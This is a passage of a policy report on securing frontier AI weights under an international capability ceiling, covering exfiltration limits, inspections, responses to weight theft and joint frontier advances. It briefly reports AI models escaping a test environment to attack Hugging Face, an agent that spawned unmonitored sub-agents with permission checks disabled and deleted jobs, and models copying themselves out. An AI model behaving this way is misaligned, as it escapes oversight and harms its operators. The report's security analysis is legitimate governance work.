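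In July the AI platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #78*; O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Nobody stole the models, but the incident matters for weight security because it shows that a model can break through the barriers around it from the inside. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at it.

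### Whether companies can protect weights at an acceptable cost

Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, argued in 2024 that companies were not on track to have good enough security. His examples are of states stealing things that their owners had strong reasons to protect. China obtained many of the designs for the F-35 fighter by first getting into less secure contractors. The fighter's intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. China also took 22 million records of people who had applied for US security clearances. It could then identify CIA officers working under diplomatic cover by checking which diplomats were missing from those records.

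He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but companies that paid for SL5 would be at a disadvantage. He thought government help was probably necessary. He also thought the problem was solvable, since it requires no new science.

Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts most of this but is more hopeful. He agrees that companies are doing too little to stop the best state hackers, and that no company could accept security that halved the speed of its research. But he thinks protecting the weights is a much smaller task than protecting everything a company knows, because the file is large, almost nobody needs direct access to it, and engineers can limit how fast data leaves a building. He would give up on protecting many algorithmic secrets, because a person can memorize one and leave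 with it.

As evidence that strong security can work, Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys that underpin secure internet connections, both of which owners have kept safe and usable. The comparison with keys is imperfect because a key is tiny and can stay inside a small dedicated device, whereas a frontier model has to run on many chips at once. Brundage notes that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside the chip that processes it, did not yet work at the scale of production models. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in current AI chips, whose makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack.

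The two disagree more about what companies will pay for than about what engineers could build. A ceiling would make companies more willing to pay, because a holder would lose less by slowing down, but it would not protect the secrets Brundage is willing to lose.

### Protections for a multi-year ceiling

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. One holder may run its model in a dozen data centres belonging to several cloud companies, and a thief needs to breach only the worst defended, so counting holders is not enough to judge the risk of theft. While the ceiling stays in place, holders have less reason to move the weights between sites for new training runs, so they could delete copies they needed during the race.

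**Isolated sites.** The draft SL5 standard puts weights in "enclaves", each inside one building and on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed software may run there, and any large transfer between enclaves must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it infeasible to spread a training run across several sites. That would be a serious drawback in a race but a minor one for a ceiling model, since nobody may lawfully train a bigger successor.

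**Limits on outgoing data.** A cap on how much data can leave an enclave protects the weights even if other defences fail, but a freeze makes it less effective. With a cap of 1 GB a day, stealing the two-terabyte ceiling model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. But researchers keep finding ways to compress models, and a copy a quarter of the size could be stolen in 500 days. That copy would be badly out of date by then in a race, but in a five-year pause the thief would still have more than three and a half years to use it. Preventing the theft of the compressed copy for the full five years would require a cap of about 0.27 GB a day (calculated for this report).

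A cap that tight would interfere with normal use. At 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, one copy of the model writes about 17 MB of text a day, so 16 copies would use up the allowance. The leading programme's 200,000 copies in the earlier example would write about 3.5 terabytes a day, more than the size of the model itself (calculated for this report). This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. For a model that serves the public, a limit on volume has to be combined with checks on the kind of data that leaves. Brundage suggests permitting only approved types of query and response and carefully reviewing anything else.

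Compression also makes stolen copies harder to trace. A compressed or retrained copy no longer matches the original file, so inspectors searching a suspect's servers for an exact match would miss it. They would have to compare how the two models behave, which requires access to the suspect's model and may be inconclusive.

**Insider controls.** The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers, with checks that range from basic screening to interviews with the person and their references. Only the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they may not work there alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

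RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought so small a number unnecessary or unworkable. The longer the ceiling lasts, the more people will have had access. If 30 people have access at any one time and 15% of them leave and are replaced each year, about 52 people will have had it after five years (calculated for this report from an assumed turnover rate).

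AI agents need the same controls as staff. Anthropic disclosed in August that an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran with permission checks turned off and outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

**Registered data centres.** An agreement could require that ceiling weights exist only at sites known to inspectors. Having a copy anywhere else would then be a breach, and the other parties would not have to prove how it got there. Scher and Thiergart estimate for MIRI that most verification technology is still years away. If they are right, the rule would at first depend on inspectors in the buildings. It would not help them find copies at undeclared sites.

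### Inspection adds access

An agreement needs inspectors to confirm that holders respect the ceiling, but each inspector is another person who might help a thief. This conflict is sharpest at SL5, where RAND would have holders use only hardware they developed themselves or got from an extremely reliable source. Inspectors need monitoring devices that the holder can't rig, so they will want to bring their own. An American holder would then have to install Chinese-approved equipment beside its weights, and a Chinese holder would have to install American-approved equipment. If every site used the same device, one flaw could expose all the holders.

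Even a small added risk matters when the target is strict. If inspection raised each holder's yearly risk of theft from 0.42% to 0.6%, the chance of a theft over five years would rise from 10% to 14% (calculated for this report). That increase may be worth accepting, since without inspection a lawful holder could secretly copy its own model to a hidden site. Nobody has measured how much risk inspection adds.

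The parties can reduce the conflict by letting inspectors check compliance without access to the weights. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and a system like this might let inspectors confirm that a data centre is running the permitted model. Inspectors could also work under escort, and their reports could count toward the limit on outgoing data.

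Written information is harder to share safely. Anthropic redacts details of its defences so that attackers can't use them, but an assessor who sees only the public version can't judge whether the defences work. The company already gives all its full-time employees the unredacted version of its security roadmap, so showing it to a few vetted assessors from the holder's own country would add little risk. Showing it to assessors from a rival state would be riskier, so each government might have to assess its own companies and let the other side check only a narrow set of agreed measurements.

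### Questions for a holder

- How many copies of the weights exist, where are they, and who can make another? A holder that can't answer this immediately is unlikely to be above SL2.
- Which attackers does the security plan exclude? If it excludes states or insiders with access, it does not cover the likeliest thieves.
- How long have the present defences been in place, and what protected the weights before then?
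- How many people, contractors and AI agents can reach the weights now, and how many have ever been able to?
- How long would a heavily compressed copy take to leave under the limit on outgoing data? The answer should be longer than the ceiling will last, and hardware should enforce the limit.
- Who last tried to steal the weights as a test, what resources did they have, and how far did they get? RAND expects such attempts from SL4 upward. A test by a small team over two weeks reveals little about an operation by a thousand people over several years.
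- How would the holder know that a control had stopped working? Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work were off for its contractors' traffic for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, and the setting that disabled them also stopped the filters' flags from being logged.
- Which of the planned improvements will be working on the day the ceiling takes effect?
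- Whom must the holder tell about a suspected theft, and how soon? In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident. Under an agreement, the duty to report should begin with suspicion, because the other parties may need months to respond and the holder may never be certain.

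## Restoring breakout time with fewer chips or a lower ceiling

When a holder reports a suspected theft, the other parties have to choose a response before they know whether anyone has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends preparing detailed plans for this situation. A coalition that does not want to raise the ceiling can confirm the theft, shut down the covert project, cut off its supply of chips, lower the ceiling, or delete the strongest weights. Inspections and chip controls act on the thief, but lowering the ceiling and deleting weights mainly affect the members that comply, so those two measures help more before a theft than after one.

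### Confirming the theft

An alarm may be false, and better security makes any given alarm more likely to be false because thefts become rarer. Suppose an alarm goes off in half of the years in which someone steals the weights and in a tenth of the years in which nobody does. If each of the five holders in the running example has a 5% yearly risk of theft, about 59% of the years with an alarm would include a real theft. If each holder met the stricter target of 0.42%, only about 10% would (calculated for this report). False alarms would also become slightly more common, because more years would pass without a theft.

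To settle such doubts quickly, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the accuser is not satisfied, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who leaves. The covert project could hardly move 10,000 chips past them, but it could send the two-terabyte model elsewhere over the internet in a few hours. Inspectors are therefore more likely to prove that a state has hidden chips than that it has stolen weights.

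Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

The more capable the stolen model, the less time the coalition has to investigate. By the earlier calculation with Gan's equation, the covert project needs 76 months to reach TED-AI from a model halfway along the scale, so a six-month investigation uses up 8% of that time. From a model nine-tenths of the way along, the project needs about nine months, and the same investigation uses up two-thirds of that time (calculated for this report).

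### Shutting down the covert project

A single inspection could end the project if it keeps all its chips in one building. It could instead split them across 625 sites with 16 chips each, the most the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspecting every site would take about 31 years (calculated for this report).

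Inspectors would therefore need one site to lead them to the others. MIRI expects this to happen, because network traffic could link the sites, and any of the technicians who would have to visit each one might report the scheme. It considers a large scattered network highly unlikely to stay secret. A few medium-sized data centres would involve fewer people. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) said small data centres were much harder to find than large ones.

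Finding only some of the chips helps less than one might expect. If research speeds up with the square root of computation, seizing half of the covert project's chips on the first day lengthens its breakout time from 76 months to 108, but to only 93 months if the seizure comes after three years (calculated for this report).

Once the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that uses force must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government.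 It must stop once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, or the attacker concludes that the threat has passed.

The grounds for these actions are work toward superintelligence and breaches of the rules on training, chips and research. If a government had copied the weights but not yet used them, the coalition might have no clear grounds to act.

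Scher points to North Korea and Iran as precedents. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In Iran, the 2025 strikes disabled thousands of centrifuges but left inspectors unable to account for the enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips but miss a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

That copy would include any improvements the project had made. After three years, the covert project would be about two-thirds of the way from Automated Coder to TED-AI. If a strike then destroyed all its chips and the government later assembled another 10,000, the new project would need 40 months to finish instead of 76 (calculated for this report).

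### Cutting off the supply of chips

The coalition can slow an undetected project by keeping new chips from reaching it. AI chips wear out, so MIRI expects the stock held by countries outside the agreement to shrink. The table shows how growth or decline in its chip stock changes the breakout time of a thief that starts with 10,000 chips. The rates of growth and decline are assumptions, and the times were calculated for this report.

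| Hidden stock of chips | Time to TED-AI from the stolen model | Time to TED-AI from an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 51 months | 119 months |
| Stays the same | 76 months | 317 months |
| Halves every five years | 100 months | Never |

In the last row, a project that began with an Automated Coder would run short of chips less than a third of the way to TED-AI. A project that began with the stolen model would still reach TED-AI, so theft may make otherwise adequate chip controls too weak.

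Hardware restrictions are still among the few measures that work after a theft. Gan finds that, for a follower that has stolen nothing, information controls can do more than hardware restrictions. Halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, Gan's simplified version of a hardware restriction, extends it to 13.5. A thief has already caught up and has little left to learn from a leader that has stopped, so of the two, only the hardware restriction still slows it. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, slowing the thief's research by a quarter means taking away 44% of its chips (calculated for this report).

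Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. The Executive Council could also cap yearly chip production so that no member stockpiles chips for a quick breakout. If inspectors could not tell what a declared data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. A state that left the agreement would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

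Most of this wouldn't affect chips that inspectors miss, which *Introducing Plan A* estimates at 1.5% of the existing stock. The MIRI draft also provides for remote shutdown, but Scher and colleagues think a version secure enough to resist states is two to five years away. Older chips would need a retrofit, and nobody could retrofit chips that inspectors hadn't found.

Some people would make chips the main limit from the start. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes restricting the chip supply heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. By Gan's equation, the leading programme would have to be cut from a million chips to about 31,000 for it to take 15 years to get from Automated Coder to TED-AI, and to about 7,700 for it to take 30 years (calculated for this report).

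### Trading the ceiling against chips

A coalition can lengthen breakout time before any theft by lowering the ceiling, reducing the number of chips, or both. The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran deal gives an example with two real models. A pause that permits GPT-6 and N chips per organisation might have about the same breakout time as one that permits the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips per organisation. The proposal includes no measurements to support these numbers.

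Gan's equation gives a way to calculate such trades. If a project starts from the ceiling model, at capability F, and has K chips, its breakout time is proportional to

(10^−F − 0.1) / √K

With the same tenfold rise in research productivity as before, lowering the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the numerator from 0.216 to 0.298, so breakout takes about 1.38 times as long. Cutting the number of chips by a factor of about 1.9 (1.38²) has the same effect. In the proposal's example, the permitted number of chips doubles, so if GPT-6 were at 0.5, Fable 5.0 would have to be at about 0.39 for the two breakout times to match (calculated for this report).

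The value of lowering the ceiling depends on where it starts. This table, calculated for this report, shows the effect of lowering it by 0.1 from three starting points for a project with 10,000 chips.

| Change in the ceiling | Breakout time before and after | Equivalent cut in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0 | 244 to 317 months | By a factor of 1.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 76 to 105 months | By a factor of 1.9 |
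| 0.9 to 0.8 | 9 to 21 months | By a factor of 5.1 |

Near TED-AI, a small reduction in the ceiling can replace a large cut in chips, although it adds fewer months. If the ceiling is at 0.9 and the coalition wants a breakout time of three years, it could either lower the ceiling to 0.69 or keep it at 0.9 and find all but about 640 of the project's 10,000 chips (calculated for this report). Lowering the ceiling would probably be easier, since the members know where the permitted models are.

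The exchange rate is accurate only if research speed rises with the square root of computation, as assumed. If speed is instead proportional to computation, lowering the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.4 adds as much breakout time as cutting chips by a factor of 1.4. If it rises with the fourth root, the factor is 3.6. A coalition that relied on the wrong figure could give up a useful model for much less extra time than it expected, so lowering both the ceiling and the number of chips would be safer.

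### Lowering the ceiling after a theft

Lowering the ceiling before a theft lengthens the breakout time of everyone who would start from the permitted model, but lowering it afterwards doesn't change the copy the thief already has. If the coalition lowers the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.4 after the theft, the covert project still starts from 0.5 and still needs 76 months.

The lower ceiling does limit what a second thief can take. With three years of the pause left and a 5% yearly risk at each of the five holders, there is a 54% chance of another theft. A second project of the same size would need 105 months from the weaker model, compared with 76 from the stronger one (calculated for this report). This advantage disappears if the first thief shares its copy. It would shrink if the best openly released model were at 0.45, because the second project could start there and finish in 90 months.

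The members that comply would meanwhile have a weaker model than the thief, so they would have less help with safety research and with defending their computers against the stolen model. They would also respond more slowly if they later had to restart development. By Gan's equation, the leading programme would need about three months to get from 0.4 back to 0.5 if it had to rediscover how to do so. If it had kept its code and data, it could retrain the ceiling model in a day and a half (calculated for this report).

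Under the MIRI draft, the emergency power to lower training limits would stop only new training runs. Existing models could stay in service, so withdrawing one would probably need a separate decision by the Executive Council.

### Deleting the strongest weights

Members could switch off a model and keep its weights to use again later, but the stored weights could still be stolen. Deleting every copy at a site removes the risk of theft from that site. The September proposal leaned toward destroying at least GPT-6 and two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable 5.1, as part of a pause.

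Deletion is hard to verify because a company could claim to have deleted a model and secretly keep a copy. The member that cheated would then have the only lawful-looking copy of a model its rivals had destroyed. Storage costs would not discourage this. *Proof of retention*, a post about the opposite problem of companies promising to preserve old models and secretly deleting them, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model for thirty years would cost about $10,000.

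An order to delete would also conflict with Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to preserve its released models' weights for at least as long as the company exists.

Retraining could undo a deletion only if the agreement allowed it. The MIRI draft would not allow it, because the ceiling model is far above the draft's limit on new training runs.

### Errors and escalation

In Gan's agreement game, every finding of a breach is true. In practice, members might restart development because of a false one. If a false finding came once every ten years on average and always set off a race, there would be a 26% chance that one ended a 36-month pause early (calculated for this report).

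An attack based on a mistake could be worse. The MIRI draft lets any member use force on "credible evidence", without the Executive Council's approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, but if its verdict requires consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Either country could also block an inspection that might have shown the evidence to be wrong. A state confident in its intelligence could therefore find it easier to attack a suspected site than to get it inspected.

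Scher and colleagues try to limit the danger by asking members not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. A government that knew it was innocent would have little reason to accept this, and a state outside the agreement would never have promised to. They argue that the agreement should state the possibility of force explicitly because a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

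Failing to act firmly is also risky. MIRI warns that members with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that they can stop a rogue project. A public accusation of theft could create that doubt even if the covert project was years from succeeding.

The table compares the options by this report's assessment.

| Option | Speed | Effect on the thief | Cost to members that comply | Can they undo it? |
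|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and inspect | About a week for a known site, possibly years for a hidden one | None until inspectors find the chips | Some loss of secrecy | Yes, except for leaked secrets |
| Seize or destroy hidden chips | Fast once the site is known | Stops the work but may miss the copy | Risk of retaliation or war | Only seizure |
| Cut off new chips | Quick to order, slow to take effect | Slows it as old chips fail | Fewer chips if production falls for everyone | Yes |
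| Lower the ceiling and store the weights | Days or weeks | None | Loss of the best model's services | Yes |
| Delete the weights | Days, but hard to verify | None | Loss of the model and of response time | Only by retraining |

When the evidence is weak, the coalition can inspect suspected sites and hold back new chips, because it can reverse both if the alarm proves false. Strikes need much stronger evidence of a covert project and of where its chips are. The case for deleting the model depends less on proving the first theft than on how likely a second one is and whether the members can do without it.

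## Advancing the permitted frontier jointly after a theft

Every response described so far leaves the thief with a model as good as the best one the members may use. In a joint advance, the members instead agree to raise the limit on permitted models and train a stronger one under shared supervision, so that they have a better model than the thief.

Nobody can take the stolen copy back, and the thief can improve it in secret while the ceiling stays fixed. But the members have nearly all the world's AI chips. In the running example, the leading programme could train a model with ten times the ceiling model's effective compute in about two weeks. The covert project, starting from the stolen weights and using the same methods, would need about 3.6 years to match it (calculated for this report). The members could then use the better AI to defend their computers, look for the hidden project and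 do safety research. They would also know the thief's model well, because they have the original.

A joint advance does not stop the covert project, which could still reach the forbidden capability later. The members would be relying on their more capable AI to protect them from the project's AI.

### Who has proposed it

No published plan appears to recommend a joint advance as the response to a theft, but several include parts of that response. Plan A comes closest. In *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China raise the ceiling simultaneously and at the same rate, "as fast as possible without compromising on safety". They do this whether or not anyone has stolen a model. A stolen copy falls behind only as a side effect, and only until the ceiling stops rising in 2035.

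AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, mentions a "CERN for AI", in which one international project would develop frontier AI and governments would keep all other projects substantially behind it. That project could carry out a joint advance, although the suggestion does not mention theft. Gan works out how fast a leader has to move to stay ahead of a racing rival, but the leader acts alone and the rival has stolen nothing. The MIRI draft keeps the halt in place instead of advancing the frontier, and relies on enforcement against anyone who breaks the halt.

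### Plan A's rules on growth and openness

Plan A favours larger training runs over new algorithms, which suits a joint advance because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. In the example, the covert project needs 3.6 years if methods stay the same. If methods became three times as efficient each year and the project could use each improvement at once, it would need only about 17 months (calculated for this report).

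Safety is another reason to favour computation. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, although mainly a critique of the plan, agrees that growth through computation is probably safer. More computation lets developers run very large models that reason in readable text, instead of smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read.

Companies may still study new algorithms, but they have to publish what they find. The Consortium, the group of governments behind the agreement, then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while in use. Outsiders notice because the research is public. American regulators object that tests done before a model's release wouldn't cover what it learns afterwards, and the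 two presidents eventually agree on a ban. By then, any covert project could have read the results too.

Publication alone will not slow algorithmic progress enough. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of the group has conceded that "the load-bearing part" of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage it, and imagines an Indian company publishing a paper too vague to reproduce while an American agency with 200 staff sorts through complaints about every other country's AI. In this scenario, tests months later suggest that the new technique may make models more inclined to scheme, but companies elsewhere have already adopted it. The commenter thinks such a system could slow progress by at most a factor of two.

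Growth through chips also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's stock of AI computation grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On these figures, one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

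Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can destroy the other's, and the chips stop working without regular messages from the rival country. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, treats this as the plan's answer to the problem. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own as well. A country that cheated could also copy its weights elsewhere before the attack.

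Forethought leans towards starting with a fixed stock of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that algorithms leak to covert projects. Better security would help, as would algorithms that work only at large scale or run badly on a covert project's hardware.

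Leaked algorithms are more dangerous after a theft, because the thief already has a strong model to apply them to. The members could avoid most of this dilemma for a single advance of the frontier by using chips they already have. The two-week training run in the example needs no new chips or methods.

### How fast the members have to move

Gan's model gives a condition for staying ahead. Suppose the leader advances at a constant speed ν and the follower's own research at a constant speed a. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. The gap therefore changes by ν − a − δG a month, where G is its present size, and settles at

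G* = (ν − a) / δ

If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes it. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually overtakes it unless the leader reaches TED-AI first.

Gan starts with the leader ahead. After a theft the gap is zero, and it grows as

G(t) = G* × (1 − e^(−δt))

At the start of Gan's scale, the leader's full pace is 0.012348 a month, the follower's own research adds 0.001616, and δ is 0.106318. At half its full pace, the leader moves at 0.006174, so the gap settles at (0.006174 − 0.001616) / 0.106318, or about 0.043, roughly three-quarters of the 0.058 by which Gan's follower originally trailed. The gap reaches 72% of its final size after a year. If the leader stopped once the gap had settled, the follower would need about 12.6 months to catch up. The table gives the same calculation, made for this report, for other speeds.

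| Leader's pace | Gap it settles at | Catch-up time at that gap | Catch-up time after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of full pace | 0.014 | 6.1 months | 4.7 months |
| Half of full pace | 0.043 | 12.6 months | 10.4 months |
| Full pace | 0.101 | 19.1 months | 16.5 months |

A leader advancing at quarter pace stays ahead but never regains the 6.89-month lead that Gan's agreement game requires. Gan finds that if both sides' computing capacity grows equally fast, the leader can stay ahead with about 0.86% of its computation on research, compared with 50% at full speed. Below that share, it can lose its lead. In one of Gan's cases, the leader devotes 0.5% to research and 25% to safety, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months despite starting six months behind.

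The lead also depends on how much the follower learns. At half pace, the catch-up time would settle at 6.3 months instead of 12.6 if δ doubled, and at about 25 months if δ halved (calculated for this report). Plan A's publication rule could therefore undo much of what a joint advance gains. Members could keep the new model's methods secret, but then outside researchers couldn't check them.

A second theft resets the gap to zero. In the running example, the chance of one within two years is 40%, as calculated earlier.

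### The size of each step and the evidence for it

Gan's model separates the danger of having a model from the danger of training a stronger one, whose properties nobody yet knows. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

hazard = (danger of the present model + danger per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is accumulated safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the danger of the next step to about 36% of what it would have been. That rate is an assumption fitted to the scenario, but it illustrates why members might wait before they advance.

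Members lose little by waiting if the thief is slow. Under the square-root rule used earlier, the covert project works at a tenth of the leader's full pace, so in a year it would get from 0.50 to 0.55 on Gan's scale. Members who waited that long and then advanced at half pace would move five times as fast as the thief and pass it after three months. This estimate was calculated for this report and leaves out what the thief learns from the members.

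Once they start, slowing down near the top of the scale can backfire. Gan compares several rules for a leader whose rival is racing. A cap on monthly risk raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader in the later stages and lets the rival catch up when models are most dangerous. Spending 5% of computation on capability research and 25% on safety throughout lowers the chance to 41%.

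All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches TED-AI, for instance because the leader intervenes against its rival. In Gan's model, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe under this assumption, but a 79% chance if the follower carries on. A joint advance depends on much the same assumption, since the thief keeps its model and chips.

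Plan A relies mainly on control for evidence that each new model is safe enough. Control means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the model does and report anything suspicious to people. Red teams, some using AIs trained to behave badly, keep trying to defeat the security. Developers also read the model's written reasoning. Members could require the existing model to pass such tests before they train a stronger one.

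*Introducing Plan A* concedes that control would not work on a superintelligence, so the plan stops at about the level of the most capable humans. A joint advance needs a similar upper limit. It could also stop earlier, once the members had regained a set lead, such as a year of catch-up time. But the thief would start closing the gap as soon as the members stopped, so they would have to find the thief's project within that year or advance again.

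### Who trains the new model and who holds it

Under Plan A, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use the models. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main measures. But having more holders of frontier weights makes another theft more likely. A CERN for AI might need only one holder, although that would concentrate the power that Plan A tries to spread.

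Several companies could instead share a few well-protected sites. Plan A's data centres have such slow outside connections that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. A coalition would need sites like these before it trained the new model.

A joint advance works best against a thief outside the agreement. A member that stole the weights would get lawful use of the new model through the advance, so the other members would gain no lead over it. Its covert project would stay behind only if its government could not get the new weights out of a monitored site. The other members could exclude it from the advance, but it might then leave the agreement and take its declared chips with it.

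### The case against raising the ceiling

Scher and colleagues argue for halting because developing superintelligence too early could lead to human extinction, conflict between states or catastrophic misuse. On this view, a theft means one covert project is working towards dangerous AI, and a joint advance would have the best-equipped developers do the same. At half its full pace, the leading programme would get from halfway along Gan's scale to TED-AI in about 15 months, while the covert project would need 76 months (calculated for this report).

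The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous each step is. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the chance of extinction, or at least of humans losing any real control over the future, at 98% if companies keep taking regular steps forward. Anyone who agrees should prefer almost any other response to a theft. The AI Futures Project is less pessimistic, but calls a long halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Supporters of a halt still need to explain how they would deal with a thief that inspectors cannot find.

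Advancing also gives thieves more to steal. In a year at half pace, the leading programme makes as much progress as the covert project would in five years. If the theft happened halfway along the scale, the covert project would have 64 months of work left after that year, but stealing the new model as well would cut this to 16 months (calculated for this report). One more theft after a successful advance would therefore leave the members much worse off than if they had not advanced.

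A rule that every theft leads to an advance would also create bad incentives. A member that wanted a higher ceiling could leak the weights itself or falsely claim that someone had stolen them. A mistaken report of a theft could also trigger an advance. Plan A partly avoids this problem because its ceiling rises on a schedule, so nobody has to prove a theft. Under an agreement with a fixed ceiling, requiring both leading powers to consent to an advance would stop either one from using a false alarm as a pretext, but it wouldn't help if both wanted an excuse to race.

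Getting that consent could be hard. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying computation but no procedure for settling disagreements before it comes to destruction. In the continual-learning episode, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until one gives way. The critic expects governments to refuse such terms in a deal that puts much of their economy at a rival's mercy. The AI Futures Project replies that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invites suggestions for improving the structure. The lack of a procedure would be especially serious after a theft, because the members would have to agree on how large a step to take while suspecting each other.

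China's position is another obstacle. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. An advance meant to restore an American lead over China would therefore probably end the agreement. The critic of Plan A doubts that China expects to fall behind, since it leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. The AI Futures Project answers that whichever country is losing ground will have more reason to want a deal.

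Raising a single ceiling for both countries meets Salib's objection but gives the United States a reason to object. Forethought warns that under Plan A, China catches up in algorithms and nearly catches up in computing power. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's total computing power, and the United States would have 35%. China would then have a much better chance of winning a race if the agreement failed.

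In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded from the September talks that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down. If so, the two governments might accept a joint advance more readily than a halt, but they would also be more likely to let the advance turn into a race.

### When an advance helps

Security has to improve before the members advance the frontier. The holder needs to find out how the thief got in, or the same method may work on the next model. If the members cut each holder's yearly risk of theft from 5% to 0.42%, the chance of another theft within two years would fall from 40% to 4% (calculated for this report). Such improvements could take years, and the members have that much time only if the thief is slow.

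Advancing the frontier jointly also requires room below the forbidden capability. To stay level with a thief, the members must raise the ceiling at least as far as the thief gets by itself. The table shows how far that is over four years for the covert project and for a larger one with a thirtieth of the leading programme's chips. A defender of Plan A estimated that share for its hidden project. The figures were calculated for this report and leave out anything the thief learns from the members.

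| Ceiling at the time of the theft | Covert project after four years | Larger project after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Automated Coder) | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | TED-AI |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | TED-AI |

If the ceiling is low when the weights are stolen, the members can stay ahead of the covert project by raising it in small steps. If the ceiling is above about 0.63, even the covert project reaches TED-AI within four years, and the members cannot stay ahead without reaching it themselves. In that case, they would do better to focus on finding the project.

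The pace the members need depends as much on the thief's chips as on the ceiling. The AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computation gives about five times the speed implies that a project with a hundredth of the leader's chips would work at a twenty-fifth of its pace, instead of the tenth assumed here. The members could then advance very slowly and still stay ahead. But by the square-root rule, a thief with a quarter of the leader's chips would move at half the leader's full pace, so the members would have to go faster than that to open any gap. Starting from halfway along the scale, they would reach TED-AI in less than 15 months.
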